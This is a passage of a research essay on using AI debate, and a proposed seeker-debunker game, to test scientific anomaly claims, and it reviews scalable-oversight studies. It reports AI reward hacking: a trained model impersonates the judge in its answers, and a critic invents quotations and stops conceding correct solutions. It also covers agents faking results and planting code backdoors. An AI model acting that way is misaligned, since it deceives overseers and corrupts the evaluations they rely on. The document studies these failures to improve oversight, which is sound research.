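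Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that claims fall into two groups. Some, like mathematical proofs, need every step to be right, and a computer could check those. Others, like most claims in science, rest on a lot of noisy evidence, and those would be stable. The claim that nothing ordinary explains an anomaly fits neither group well, because it needs every step to be right but rests on noisy measurements.

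### A hidden mistake and a long list

Both agents can obfuscate, in different ways. The seeker can present a long analysis with a mistake buried in it. The AI social scientist of Li and colleagues makes dozens of choices that each look reasonable, and a seeker working through a detector's archive would do the same. This need not be deliberate, since the seeker may have missed the mistake itself.

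Suppose about 20% of analyses like this one contain a serious flaw. If the debunker reads the whole analysis and finds nothing, it can say only that there may still be a flaw somewhere. The better the debunker is at finding flaws, the more strongly its failure to find one suggests that the analysis is sound. The honest debaters in 2020 had no way to convince the judge that somebody would have found a flaw if there had been one.

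A laboratory can measure this by planting errors, such as a wrong sign or a shifted calibration, in copies of past analyses and counting how many the debunker catches, much as Bob multiplied his own primes. If the debunker catches 90%, its failure to find anything lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 2%. If it catches only 30%, the chance is still about 15%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the laboratory can plant only the kinds it can imagine.

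The debunker can obfuscate with a long list of possible causes. Suppose it says that the excess has a 20% chance of being genuine and a 2% chance of coming from each of 40 ordinary causes, from cosmic rays to a bad solder joint. This is the attack on an honest argument from the physics debates, in which one side insists on a flaw but can't locate it. Each cause needs its own test, and somebody has to pay for it. If the debunker's probabilities are right, progress is slow:

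| Causes ruled out | Probability that the anomaly is genuine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 39 | 91% |
| 40 | 100% |

The payoffs proposed earlier give the debunker no reason to do this, because it must name one cause per follow-up and state a probability. An honest debunker whose best guess has a 2% chance of removing the excess earns an average of 0.02², or 0.0004 points. The follow-up controls for only one of the 40 causes, so the excess survives 98% of the time, and the seeker earns 10 points even though the excess still has about an 80% chance of having an ordinary cause. The seeker-debunker payoffs therefore let through false delicate claims, the opposite error to that of prover-estimator debate, which rejects true ones.

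### Refuting a result without finding the mistake

An experiment can test a conclusion directly, as the test for composite numbers does, so nobody has to find the hidden mistake in the argument. Suppose another laboratory builds its own detector, writes its own analysis and looks for the excess. If this is the fair test described earlier, finding no excess lowers the probability of a genuine anomaly from 30% to 4%, even if the seeker's analysis had a million steps. The seven neutrinos that ICARUS timed would have counted heavily against OPERA's result even if nobody had found the loose fibre.

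Bob also had a test of this kind, but the judge had to take its correctness on trust. This is less of a problem with a replication, because the laboratory can run it without following anybody's argument. The seeker can still answer that the replication has a flaw somewhere, and sometimes the seeker will be right. A real example of this deadlock is the unexplained conflict between the experiments that collide electrons with positrons.

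More replications can break such a tie and also change the form of the argument. Suppose nine instruments look for the excess and eight of them see it. Four of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 8/4 = 2, compared with 20 for the list of causes. This gives the seeker a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest this kind of voting for delicate claims in general, but it requires independent evidence, and their protocol doesn't check for independence. If all nine instruments came from one factory, their agreement may be very weak evidence that the excess is real.

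When a replication fails to catch a flaw, it is usually because it repeats the method that contains the flaw. If the second laboratory runs the seeker's code on fresh data, a wrong sign in the code will produce the same false excess. OPERA's own repeat measurement used the same loose fibre. Writing new code is safer, but two AI agents may well make the same mistake independently, given that the leading models' predictions of experiments agreed more closely with one another than with the measurements. Even a new apparatus doesn't help if the flaw is in the theoretical prediction, as the dispute over the muon showed.

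Some events can't be repeated. A star explodes once, and the first test may use up the only sample. If channel 412 recorded a single burst one night in March, the laboratory can watch the channel for years without learning much about whether the burst came from a rare event in the sky or a passing truck. The best substitute for repeating the observation is a second instrument that happened to be recording that night. Without one, the two agents can only argue over the old record, and a mistake in the analysis is as hard to find as it was for the physics debaters.

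### Causes nobody has thought of

The seeker's list may be incomplete, however carefully the seeker checks it. Li and colleagues require a breakdown of a claim to give the right answer whenever all the sub-claims are answered correctly. The argument "None of these 20 causes, therefore no ordinary cause" breaks that rule if there is a twenty-first cause.

The seeker could add a sub-claim that no other cause exists. But every branch of the argument has to end in a question the oracle can answer, and no measurement can settle whether another cause exists. A person could give an opinion, but the experiment was supposed to replace opinions. So the debate theorems can cover the claim about the list, but not the claim the laboratory cares about.

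Unlisted causes do turn up in practice, as the loose fibre at OPERA and the vibrating plates at Fermilab did.

Suppose an anomaly has a 1% chance of being genuine, a 79% chance of having a cause on the list and a 20% chance of having an unnamed ordinary cause. If the laboratory rules out everything on the list beyond doubt, the chance that the anomaly is genuine rises only to about 5%. If an independent apparatus then finds the same excess, with the error rates of the fair test, the chance rises to about 47%. The replication raises the chance more than all 20 checks together because it catches unnamed causes as readily as named ones, except for any that both instruments share.

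The debunker's stated probability is a forecast of whether the excess will survive the follow-up. An excess with an unnamed ordinary cause survives just as a genuine one does, so a debunker could have a perfect forecasting record even if most of the surviving anomalies had ordinary causes. To find out whether they did, the laboratory would have to re-measure a sample of past survivors with a different instrument. It could withhold part of the seeker's 10 points until those results came in.

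## Unequal budgets for claiming, explaining and testing

A second instrument is often the best way to find a hidden mistake, but someone has to own it and pay for its use. The seeker and the debunker may differ in computation, skill, access to data or apparatus, and money for experiments. More computation lets an agent search an archive faster, and more skill lets it find the right cause in fewer attempts. Access determines whether it can see the raw readings or use the detector, and money limits how often it can run the detector.

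Debate theory deals thoroughly only with unequal computing power. Doubly-efficient debate lets an honest side with modest computing power beat a liar with unlimited power, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the game so that both provers can query the same oracle. No debate theorem, including this one, helps a debunker that can't take the readings its opponent takes.

The theory of AI debate assumes that the debaters are skilled. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that its guarantees apply only after training has converged, so they offer no protection if no agent has learned the honest strategy. The theory represents money as the number of questions the verifier asks, but doesn't specify who pays for the answers.

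### Scanning is cheaper than checking

Suppose the seeker reports every channel that reads at least three standard deviations above the prediction. If the readings follow a bell curve and only chance is at work, each channel has a probability of 0.00135 of crossing that line. With 1,000 channels, the expected number of false anomalies is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.00135 = 1.35$$

If the channels are independent, there is a 74% chance of at least one false anomaly. The laboratory can cope with that. But the seeker could split the archive into 1,000 time periods and check every channel in each, which makes a million comparisons and about 1,350 false anomalies. The extra scanning might take a few hours of computing, but following up each claim for a week on one detector would take 26 years.

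The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple comparisons, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 1,000 channels, the laboratory requires a p-value of 0.00005 in each, or about 3.9 standard deviations. The last column of the table shows how this stricter threshold affects detection of a genuine excess that averages four standard deviations. Without the correction, the seeker would report such an excess 84% of the time.

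| Comparisons | False anomalies at three standard deviations | Corrected threshold (standard deviations) | Genuine excess reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 3.9 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 135 | 4.9 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,350 | 5.3 | 9% |

The loss of sensitivity is serious, but measuring for longer can make up for it. The significance of a real excess grows with the square root of the measuring time, so a seeker that makes a million comparisons instead of 1,000 needs to measure for about 1.9 times as long to reach the threshold.

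A correction works only if the laboratory knows the number of comparisons. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* applies Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict, within families of tests that the paper declares. A seeker could declare 1,000 comparisons but make a million, and about 50 flukes would then pass the threshold of 3.9. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to log every search or run the searches itself.

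A stake on each claim avoids this problem. Under the earlier payoffs, a claim is worth filing only if its odds of surviving are better than 1 to 10. Suppose one channel in 10,000 has a genuine excess, again averaging four standard deviations, and that the follow-up always gives the right answer. The reading must then improve the odds by a factor of about 1,000. A reading of z standard deviations multiplies them by

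$$e^{4z-8}$$

so the seeker should file only when z is above 3.7. If it moves on to far-fetched combinations, of which only one in ten million is genuine, its best threshold rises to about 5.5. The seeker applies its own correction, and the laboratory never has to count the comparisons.

### Explaining can be too easy

The debunker's advantage comes from nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities, such as a detector's gain, that affect the readings but that the experiment is not trying to measure. Every prediction depends on them, and a debunker that can adjust enough of them can explain away a real signal. If each of the 1,000 channels has its own freely adjustable gain, the accepted law can fit any set of 1,000 readings.

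Particle physicists allow such adjustments but charge for them. D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021), in *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine*, do this by comparing two fits to the same data. The first keeps the accepted law and adjusts only the nuisance parameters, ν. The second also lets a small neural network, with parameters w, change the predicted distribution. The test statistic is

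$$t = 2\ln\frac{\max_{w,\nu}\,\mathcal{L}(H_{w,\nu}\mid D)\,\mathcal{L}(\nu\mid A)}{\max_{\nu}\,\mathcal{L}(R_{\nu}\mid D)\,\mathcal{L}(\nu\mid A)}$$

R is the law, H is the alternative, D is the data and A is a separate set of calibration measurements. The likelihood 𝓛 measures how probable the observations are under a hypothesis. The factor 𝓛(ν | A) is the penalty, because it shrinks as ν moves away from the value the calibration supports.

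D'Agnolo and colleagues write t as τ − Δ. Both terms measure improvement in fit over the law at its calibrated settings. Δ is the improvement from adjusting the instrument alone, and τ is the improvement from adjusting the instrument and adding a new effect. It is natural to think of Δ as the debunker's case and t as what is left for the seeker, although one analyst carries out both fits.

Suppose the law predicts 100 counts in channel 412, the detector records 130, and calibration leaves the predicted background uncertain by 10 counts. Chance scatter is about 10 counts, so the excess is three standard deviations and the misfit is (30/10)² = 9. The debunker's best move is to raise the background by 15 counts. That leaves a misfit of (15/10)² = 2.25 and adds a calibration penalty of 2.25, for a total of 4.5. The seeker's alternative fits the reading exactly without adjusting the calibration.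 So τ is 9, Δ is 4.5 and t is 4.5, which corresponds to √4.5 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations.

If the calibration uncertainty is s counts, the same calculation gives

$$t = \frac{30^2}{10^2 + s^2}$$

The squares of independent uncertainties add, so many small effects can together make an excess much less significant. One effect with an uncertainty of 5 counts leaves the excess at 2.7 standard deviations, but ten such effects reduce it to 1.6. Without calibration data, s has no upper limit and the excess loses all significance.

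Measuring for longer is a poor remedy. If the detector ran 100 times as long and the background stayed uncertain by 10%, the excess would reach only 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 30 if the background were known exactly. Reducing the calibration uncertainty from 10 counts to 2 in the original run would give 2.9 standard deviations. The laboratory should therefore buy a better reference lamp before more detector time.

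How easily a signal can be detected also depends on its shape. D'Agnolo and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with about 2,000 events, where the total number of events and the measurement scale were each uncertain by 5% to 15%. A broad excess became much harder to detect as the uncertainty grew, because stretching the scale produces a similar shape. A narrow peak remained just as easy to detect, because changing the total or the scale can't create one.

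The seeker's flexibility also raises the value of t needed to claim an anomaly. The neural network in this test had 13 adjustable parameters, so t averaged about 13 even when there was nothing to find. A result of three standard deviations requires t to be about 34, compared with 9 for a single excess specified in advance.

The comparison is fair only if both sides have the resources to do their fits well. In one simulated experiment with no new effect, t was 217. A large error in scale had pushed a few readings above 13, while the reference simulation had no events beyond about 11, so the network treated those readings as new physics. A debunker that can't run enough simulation will let through false anomalies of this kind. Conversely, the method can't detect a genuine effect that changes the control data in exactly the same way as the data under test.

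### When one side owns the detector

Debate researchers have studied unequal access mostly by hiding a text from the judge. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, both debaters could read an article and the judge could not. Software checked that the debaters' quotes appeared in the article. Judges were more accurate with a debate than when they answered without the article or a debate, but not more accurate than when they could read the article. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) calls this arrangement information-asymmetric debate.

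This is much easier than the problem a debunker faces when the seeker owns the only detector. In a debate over a hidden article, if Alice quotes a misleading sentence, Bob can quote the next one. A debunker without access to the data can't see what the seeker left out. A quotation checker, or a digital signature on each reading, would show that the seeker's evidence is real but not that it is complete. Suppose the detector ran for 20 weeks and the seeker releases only the week with the largest excess. The debunker can't see the other 19, and there is a 37% probability that at least one of the 20 weeks will show an excess of two standard deviations by chance alone.

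Extra skill or computation can't replace the missing weeks, so experiments on unequal skill may be a poor guide to what happens when time is unequal. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a gap in skill in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They deliberately gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers. A more capable model debated, and less capable models or people without expertise in the subject judged.

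*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring the extra reward an agent gets for arguing for the true answer instead of the false one. This measure works for both kinds of gap. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after an agent argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.4 after an agent argues for that instead. With logarithmic rewards, the difference is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If sole access to the data lets an agent arguing for the false answer reach 0.8 as well, the difference is zero and honesty earns no extra reward. A laboratory could add artificial excesses to some datasets and compare this figure when the debunker has access to the data and when it doesn't.

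The most direct solution is for the laboratory to store a full copy of the data before the seeker analyses it. If the dispute needs new measurements and a second detector is too expensive, the laboratory can reserve part of the existing detector's time for the debunker. It could also count missing records against whoever holds them, but this would sometimes punish a seeker whose records were lost by accident.

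### Measuring the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins about 9% of the time. The researchers rated each model separately as overseer and as adversary, and compared these ratings with its general ability, measured by public votes on chatbot answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the adversary's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

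| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after a debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

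Debate looks by far the best, but 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates are also extrapolated from fitted lines, and they allow for oversight in stages, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so today's models might give different results.

The gap in the debate game is between the judge and the debaters. A gap between seeker and debunker is more like Backdoor Code, where one player hides a flaw and the other looks for it. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. If seekers behave the same way, a stronger one would mainly give the debunker more claims to check, and a stake can limit the number of claims.

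A more mechanical judge may be less affected by the gap. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could detect agents that had faked their results. The judges were right 78–85% of the time when the agent had 7 billion parameters, but only 62–71% of the time when it had 72 billion. The paper also tested a method in which a language model extracts simple facts from the agent's record and a logic program checks them against written rules. The program would catch, for example, a hotel booking that starts the day before the flight arrives. This method was right 91–96% of the time, whatever the agent's size.

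On two other sets of tasks, the same method scored only 64–84%. All these figures measure agreement with a panel of three AI models, whose answers were treated as correct. The language model can also misread a fact or leave out a rule, much as a follow-up experiment can miss a cause that nobody has proposed.

A larger budget for one side doesn't necessarily help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models and found that debate beat consultancy in three of them, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers in those three pairs, but not in the other two, where debate didn't help. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant doubled the computation for consultancy but did not close the gap with debate. Before paying for a debunker, a laboratory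 could check whether the debunker's forecasts are better than the laboratory's own first guess.

Extra rounds of argument may partly make up for a weak judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training with a weakened judge that saw an answer, an objection and a rebuttal produced a model almost as accurate as training with the normal judge that saw only the answer and the objection.

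### Four ways to even the odds

Equal budgets can favor the seeker because investigating a claim can take much more computing than finding an anomaly. Suppose one comparison takes one unit of computing and a proper investigation of one claim takes 10,000. With a million units each, the seeker can produce about 1,350 chance anomalies at three standard deviations, but the debunker can investigate only 100 of them. The laboratory would do better to fund the debunker for each claim filed and limit the number of claims.

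Deducting the points for the follow-up from the loser discourages a flood of weak claims, but it can also deter the debunker. Suppose the debunker is 70% sure that a claim is false, and it gains 1 point if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. Contesting the claim loses 0.8 points on average, so the debunker concedes and a claim that is probably false goes untested. By contrast, an agent with almost no points left can gamble because it has little to lose. The laboratory can prevent this by requiring a deposit of points, though that would keep out a seeker with a good claim but few points.

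A shared testing fund lets poor agents compete, but both sides will request more tests when tests are free. If the fund covers ten tests a month and there are 1,350 claims, somebody has to choose which claims to test, and persuasion becomes a problem again, as it was for the neutral planner. Drawing lots would keep persuasion from affecting the choice, but a strong claim would have the same chance of being tested as a fluke, less than 1%.

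The earlier rule that the debunker must name one testable cause requires almost no extra resources. In the example with ten small calibration effects, the debunker would have to choose one, and the excess would be 2.7 standard deviations instead of 1.6. But sometimes ten small errors do add up to an excess. The laboratory could allow a combination if the debunker specifies a calibration measurement for each part, but someone would then have to pay for ten measurements.

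| Remedy | Main cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Computing for both sides | Favours the side with the cheaper job |
| Loser pays | Falls on whoever is wrong | Deters cautious or poor agents |
| Shared testing fund | Instrument time, paid by the laboratory | Too many requests, and lobbying over which to grant |
| Debunker names a testable cause | Very little | Overlooks combined and unknown causes |

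The best first steps seem to be requiring the seeker to put up a stake on each claim and the debunker to name a cause for each objection, since these rules cost little and restrain both sides. But neither rule gives the debunker measurements it can't take itself. If the seeker owns the only detector, the laboratory also needs a fund, which it should spend first on access to the data and on calibration.

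## What trials with AI systems have found

Most early trials of debate hid a text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues recount that the first ones, in which people debated for only one or two turns, did not make judges noticeably more accurate. Studies in 2023 and 2024 had more success, first with strong human debaters and then with language models that quoted from the hidden text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training a model to debate against itself raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain. Kenton and colleagues also tried debate on tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics, logic and questions about pictures. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for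 the wrong answer half the time. When the judge was weaker than the debaters but had the same information, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

### The critic's first message

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies this harder case, where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves the problem. Another copy, the critic, accepts or disputes the answer and gives reasons. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is right. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. This baseline is fairer than the one in the 2024 trials because no model has to argue for an answer it judges wrong.

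The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles right answers and wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked something out for itself when its verdict was correct.

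| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge did its own check, consultancy | Judge did its own check, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
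| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy did better. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

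Every critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this gap can't explain why debate failed in two pairs. In those pairs, the critics had no advantage over the judges, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were a witness's testimony. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the results don't show which mattered more. With only five pairs, the paper calls its explanation a hypothesis.

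*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree (a branching network) of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program treated any total of at least n as possible, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge worked through the case of three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

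In the failure, the proposer's program gave the right result for every n except 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for n = 0, and overruled the critic with high confidence. Running the program once would have exposed the mistake.

The seeker-debunker game requires that run even if nobody finds the objection convincing, so a judge that summarises objections instead of checking them should do less harm.

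Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts in the three pairs where debate helped, and scores stayed about the same. This is mildly encouraging for a game in which the debunker makes one objection and the laboratory then tests it. But these models were only prompted to debate, and training might teach them to use the later turns better.

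Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks before anyone relies on debate for a new kind of task. The first is to measure whether the critic's verdicts are more accurate than the judge's on a small set of problems with known answers. The second is to read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests what the critic says. If either check fails, they expect more rounds of argument to help little.

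### Training both sides

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examines what happens when the agents learn from the game. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to please the judge without doing the task any better.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The same network played both Alice and Bob, and a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. In the one-turn version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her answer was right. In the two-turn version, Bob critiqued her solution before the judge decided. The three-turn version also gave Alice a rebuttal. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the remaining share.

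The researchers had an answer key, but used it only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where it supplied the rewards.

| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critique gained only 2 percentage points, or about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but states that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

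The more important difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept most of her accuracy. The difference matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

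A third turn made no difference with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, three turns worked better than two, and two better than one. The finding that rebuttals add little came from stronger judges and models that had not trained in the game, so the two results are compatible.

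With the weakened judge, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claim that she had misread the problem. In the three-turn version, Alice learned to answer with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Accuracy still improved, so debate can apparently work even when the arguments are poor.

Bob could also fool the ordinary judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. The paper says that debate training will probably lead to players hacking the judge unless developers restrict them. It contrasts its results with a concurrent study on easier problems, where accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

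The seeker-debunker game wouldn't need a word limit to protect its judge, though its agents could still exploit the choice of test.

Bob's behaviour also supports a concern about the simplest way to reward a debunker, which is to reward it only when a claim fails. Bob's default prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because he got no reward for conceding. Training similarly overrode an instruction for Alice to give wrong answers. Asking a debunker to be fair is therefore unlikely to be enough if its reward favours objecting to everything.

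One further experiment tested a reward close to the one proposed for the debunker. The researchers trained only Bob, using the answer key, and kept Alice fixed. When they rewarded him for saying correctly whether Alice's answer was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. A debunker rewarded for accurate forecasts has the easier task, since it doesn't have to convince anybody. But its forecasts would be scored by follow-up experiments, which take time, cost money and can be wrong, unlike an answer key.

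Learning from true answers also has a drawback. When the rewards came from the answer key, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the rewards came from the judge. The difference between the two gaps grew when the model trained on only a fifth of the problems. The paper suggests that a judge has much the same blind spots on every question, so a trick that fools it on one will work on others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. A laboratory can run only a few follow-up experiments, so a seeker trained on their results might easily learn the quirks of one detector instead of how to recognise an anomaly.

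Training only one side to save effort may not work. In preliminary runs where Bob, the critic, was an existing model that did not learn, Alice did no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. If the same holds for anomalies, a seeker would soon become too good for an off-the-shelf debunker.

### Human and AI judges

Both 2026 trials above used AI judges. Carro and colleagues compared AI judges with human judges, and asked whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three turns of up to 100 words. The human trials involved 507 people, grouped so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

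One false belief was that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Someone who believes this is likely to answer a question about American policy on supersonic flight incorrectly, so the debaters have something to correct.

| Judge | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
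| People, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

People's accuracy rose by 16 points after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy. Even after a debate, they answered only 58% of two-option questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The AI judges in the table were far more accurate at the start, so they had less room to improve. Results were mixed in the other settings with AI judges, and in most of them debate produced no gain comparable to the one for people.

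Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement instead of the one they had heard debated. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is not evidence of that.

Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When similar models discussed a case as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer. On panels of different models, the minority with the wrong answer switched more often. A laboratory that asks several copies of one model whether a surviving excess breaks a law should therefore not rely much on their agreement.

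The people who interpret an instrument's readings have beliefs that may need correcting. A physicist who hears of an anomaly starts out confident that the law holds, and is nearly always right. The difficult case is the rare genuine anomaly. None of these trials had a judge whose starting belief was as reliable as the physicist's.

### Refuting agents in science

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents in a simulated world where an accepted theory turns out to be false. An introduction teaches the agents that every object is separate and works at its own rate. This theory predicts the introductory cases exactly, but readings in five different areas then depart from it, because several visible objects can belong to one hidden individual that acts through only one of them at a time.

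The agent has 200 actions to spend on moving, waiting, taking readings and intervening. The researchers listed 18 findings in advance, and a finding counts when the agent has both produced the evidence and stated what follows from it. They tested eleven models in a plain setup, then gave five of the models one of three aids:

- Self-critique makes the agent regularly rewrite a summary of its best explanation and of whatever contradicts it.
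- Falsification makes the agent keep rival explanations, each with predictions, and screen its next test by which of them the test could refute. The idea comes from POPPER.
- Evolution varies a set of candidate explanations and keeps those that best fit past events.

| Aid | Extra findings, out of 18 | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
| Falsification | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 |
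| Evolution | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the aids clearly helped. Falsification was no better than self-critique, although it needed about twenty times as many extra model calls. It did change how the agents worked, reducing the number of runs with no intervention from 18 of 39 in the plain setup to 5 of 39. The agents ran more of the tests they had been told to look for, but learned little more from them.

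A better agent made far more difference. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its own company's agent software, averaged 7.6 and 7.1 findings per run, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models in the plain setup. Both the models and the software differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The falsifying agent in this trial both proposed and tested its explanations. It had no opponent and no reward for refuting anything, so it was not a debunker, and the results are weak evidence about competition. They do suggest that telling an agent to attack its own ideas has limited value.

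This simulated world also shows a problem with the seeker-debunker game. Each of the five anomalies has a plausible local explanation, such as a capacity limit in one area or a clash between channels in another, but an agent can find the hidden law only by combining evidence from several areas. If a laboratory judged these anomalies one at a time, a debunker could offer a separate local cause for each, and a follow-up confined to one area might well support it. The debunker could win all five rounds even though the accepted theory was false. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to let the seeker file a single claim about several anomalies, and then test a prediction that would not follow from any combination of local causes.

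Agents seem bad at building such a claim. When they had to find the explanation themselves, the eleven models rejected the theory they had been taught in an average of 46% of runs, but none proposed the hidden individuals. A seeker in the game can earn its reward by rejecting the theory, without proposing an explanation.

Xing's *TRIAGE* applies refutation to drug discovery. More than 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because the biological target, such as a protein the drug is meant to block, was the wrong one. In TRIAGE, one agent nominates targets and two adversarial agents try to refute the nominations. One adversary searches for published evidence, and the other simulates the effects of disturbing the target. Xing tests the system on the outcomes of past clinical trials, which are an attractive substitute for a follow-up experiment because the trials have already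 been paid for.

TRIAGE shows that researchers are building refuting agents for science, but its conference abstract gives no scores, so it does not yet show how well they work. A system that rejected every target, like the debunker that dismisses every claim, would be right more than nine times in ten if the benchmark had the same failure rate as real trials. The models' training data may also include reports of famous trial failures, in which case the models would be reproducing those results instead of predicting them.

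Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave agents the research questions from three published papers about AI, hid the papers' findings, and counted how many the agents rediscovered. Their own system, Station, a simulated research community of six agents, rediscovered 62.7% of the findings. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 rediscovered 15.4%. It was prompted to use adversarial agents throughout and to stop only when its conclusions had survived an adversarial audit.

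Du and Chung did not measure the effect of the audits, and the two systems differ in many other ways, so the gap does not show that audits are useless. On one task, the systems that did badly seem to have decided early on to measure unsuitable things. An audit can find errors in a conclusion without revealing that the question was poor.

Station includes two features that keep agents on hard questions. A supervisor refuses most requests to abandon a research direction early, and regular reviews assess whether a human expert would find the work worthwhile. Removing both reduced the share of findings recovered on one task from 75.8% to 57.9%. A seeker rewarded for each surviving anomaly has the opposite incentive, to move on to whatever is easiest to confirm.

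### Answer keys instead of experiments

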